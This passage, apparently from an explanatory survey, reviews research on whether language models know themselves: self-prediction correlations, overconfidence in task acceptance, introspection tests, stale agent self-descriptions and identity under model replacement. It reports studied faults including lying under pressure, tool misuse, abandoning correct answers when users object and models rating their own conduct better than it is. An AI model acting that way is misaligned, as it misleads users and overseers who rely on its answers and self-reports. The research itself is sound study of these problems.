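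An add-on module could report changes to a model without relying on the model's existing self-description. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a module that researchers train on many fine-tuned copies of one model, each paired with an account of how its behaviour has changed. They then attach the module to a copy that wasn't used in training and ask how fine-tuning changed that copy.

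### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

A model's self-description can also be wrong when nobody has changed the model. Blandfort and Pawar tested nine language models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine sets of tasks. The tasks covered faults such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in each type of situation, then correlated these rates with various predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted rates rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

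| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked instead about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last three rows matter most. In the third, the model was given the same test questions, but the researchers no longer mentioned it when asking for the prediction, and the prediction was no worse. In the fourth, other models' combined self-descriptions described a model better than its own self-description did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that language models have a theory of AI assistants, presumably learned from text about such assistants, and very little knowledge of their own peculiarities.

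Giving a model its own record, with the test questions left out, raised the correlation somewhat, to 0.19, but a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. The most capable models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

On tasks where a high rate was bad, models consistently predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked how often it would abandon correct answers, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every academic subject, so its predictions did not show in which subjects it was most likely to give in.

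### Estimates of ability

Blandfort and Pawar also asked models to predict how well they would do in different academic subjects. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their real results when they saw only a description of the task, and 0.43 when they saw the questions. Other models' results were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83. The same subjects were mostly hard for all the models, and about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to a model, so there was little individual knowledge for a self-model to contain.

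Models gave higher estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. This doesn't prove that they overestimated themselves, since a model may be better than the average agent it imagines. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut compared models' estimates with their actual success and found every model they tested overconfident. Most could still tell to some extent which tasks they were more likely to complete.

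That study also let models decide whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so their overconfidence led them to accept tasks they should have declined. Suppose a model gains 1 point if it succeeds at a task and loses 1 point if it fails. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to gain 0.6 points, so it accepts. But if its true chance is 40%, it loses 0.2 points on average, whereas an accurate self-model would have led it to decline and lose nothing.

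Some models became less overconfident after failing in the same session, and made better choices as a result, but others didn't. A model could also keep its high estimate by attributing its failures to unclear instructions, much as the delivery robot attributed its failures to the roads.

### Access or inference

Researchers disagree about whether any of this shows that models have access to their own workings. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and isn't contained in or derived from its training data. They take Llama's advantage over GPT-4o as evidence of introspection.

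Song and colleagues object that two models may differ in many ways that make each hard for the other to predict, and that a fairer test would use a predictor almost identical to the model it predicts. They therefore tested 21 open models, including some of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

One of their tests used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ can be read directly:

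$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated how strongly it favoured one answer. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should match the probabilities it assigns to the sentences better than they match a very similar model's. The match was closer between more similar models, but being the same model gave no further advantage. Most models could pick the grammatical sentence by either method, so a failure to understand the question doesn't explain the result.

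These findings are compatible with Binder and colleagues' if a model has to learn to use the information it has about itself. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to do this, but Guo and colleagues did, and found signs that their model's explanation had become connected to its behaviour. They copied internal values from the model's processing of one question into its processing of another, and measured the effects on its answer and its explanation. Changes that altered one tended to alter the other, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose explanations had failed to keep up.

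This is some of the best evidence that a self-report can depend on the process it describes, but it comes from a narrow task. The question about the model's behaviour contained the original prompt, so the model could work out its answer again and report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any explicit awareness of how they process information. It also cites a test in which two decision rules applied equally well, and models predicted which one they would follow only slightly better than chance.

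A model's self-reports can keep up with changes to it whether or not it introspects. If the model worked out its answer afresh each time, its self-reports would stay up to date even if it had no information about how it produced them.

### Restoring a self-description but not the memory

Many agents built on language models also have a written self-description, which the software adds to every prompt. An engineer can read and correct this text, but the agent may have changed elsewhere. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested what happens when someone restores the old text but leaves the agent's memory unchanged.

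The original self-description emphasised careful reasoning and uncertainty. The edited one told the agent to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In some conditions, the agent also went through training conversations in which users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and it could choose to save those conversations to memory. Tallam then gave it five difficult tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 scored them.

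| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | From training conversations | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From training conversations | 5.4 | 3.6 |

After the restoration, the share of the change that remained was

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

After the agent's original description of itself as careful was restored, about two thirds of its shift towards decisiveness remained. The description had once been accurate, but it was now a stale self-model.

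The experiment used five tasks, one family of models and another model as judge, so it is only a demonstration. It also had no control agent that went through the same training conversations but kept the original description throughout. Users in those conversations wanted fast, confident answers, so such an agent might have become just as decisive without the edit. In that case, the memory alone would have changed the agent, and the edited description would have had no lasting effect.

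Tallam ran a second pilot with two models and ten tasks, measuring how much the text of the answers changed instead of using a judge. On average, the measured difference in meaning from the original answers was about 80% as large after the restoration as before it. But the memory now consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and adding almost anything to a prompt can change a model's reply. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate this effect from a lasting effect of the edit.

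### Agents that rewrite their own descriptions

An agent could instead update its own self-description. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let 25 simulated agents do this in a world where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a current one, both listing its values, goals, personality and moral limits. It could edit the current profile when it had built up enough important memories.

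Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another revised its profile five times without completing a trade and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

More agents updated their profiles when the software let them reflect sooner. In 40-step runs, five agents made a revision at the lowest memory threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. On average, the first revision came after about 19, 27 and 35 steps respectively. These are small numbers from a single model, and many agents died before they could reflect.

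The edits also don't establish that the agents had changed. The software showed each agent both profiles and asked whether it was now different, which may have suggested that it should be. Ng and colleagues counted changes to the text, not to behaviour, and the software did nothing to make agents respect their own limits. Even an accurate update may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes act on outdated facts even when the correction is in their prompt.

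### Moving an agent to a new model

When a company replaces the language model behind an agent, it usually keeps the agent's self-description and memory. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agent then behaves as before by giving the same files to three models. The files described an assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable, and recorded three occasions when it had resisted pressure to break them. The researchers had written these memories, so none of the models had made the decisions described.

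The researchers first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace decision with a clear rule and challenged its answer. Every agent promised strong compliance in every run. After the challenge, the version running on Gemma followed the rules 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. Gemma's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, though the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

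The promises therefore did not indicate a change in behaviour. They may have been too easy to make, since models without the files made them too. Asking what the agent would do in a particular case might have revealed more.

The files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no significant difference to the other two models. Without them, Gemma would have been the least compliant of the three. The researchers also told the agent in a note that its underlying software had changed but its identity and values had not, and asked it to correct any drift it noticed. This had no significant effect on any of the models.
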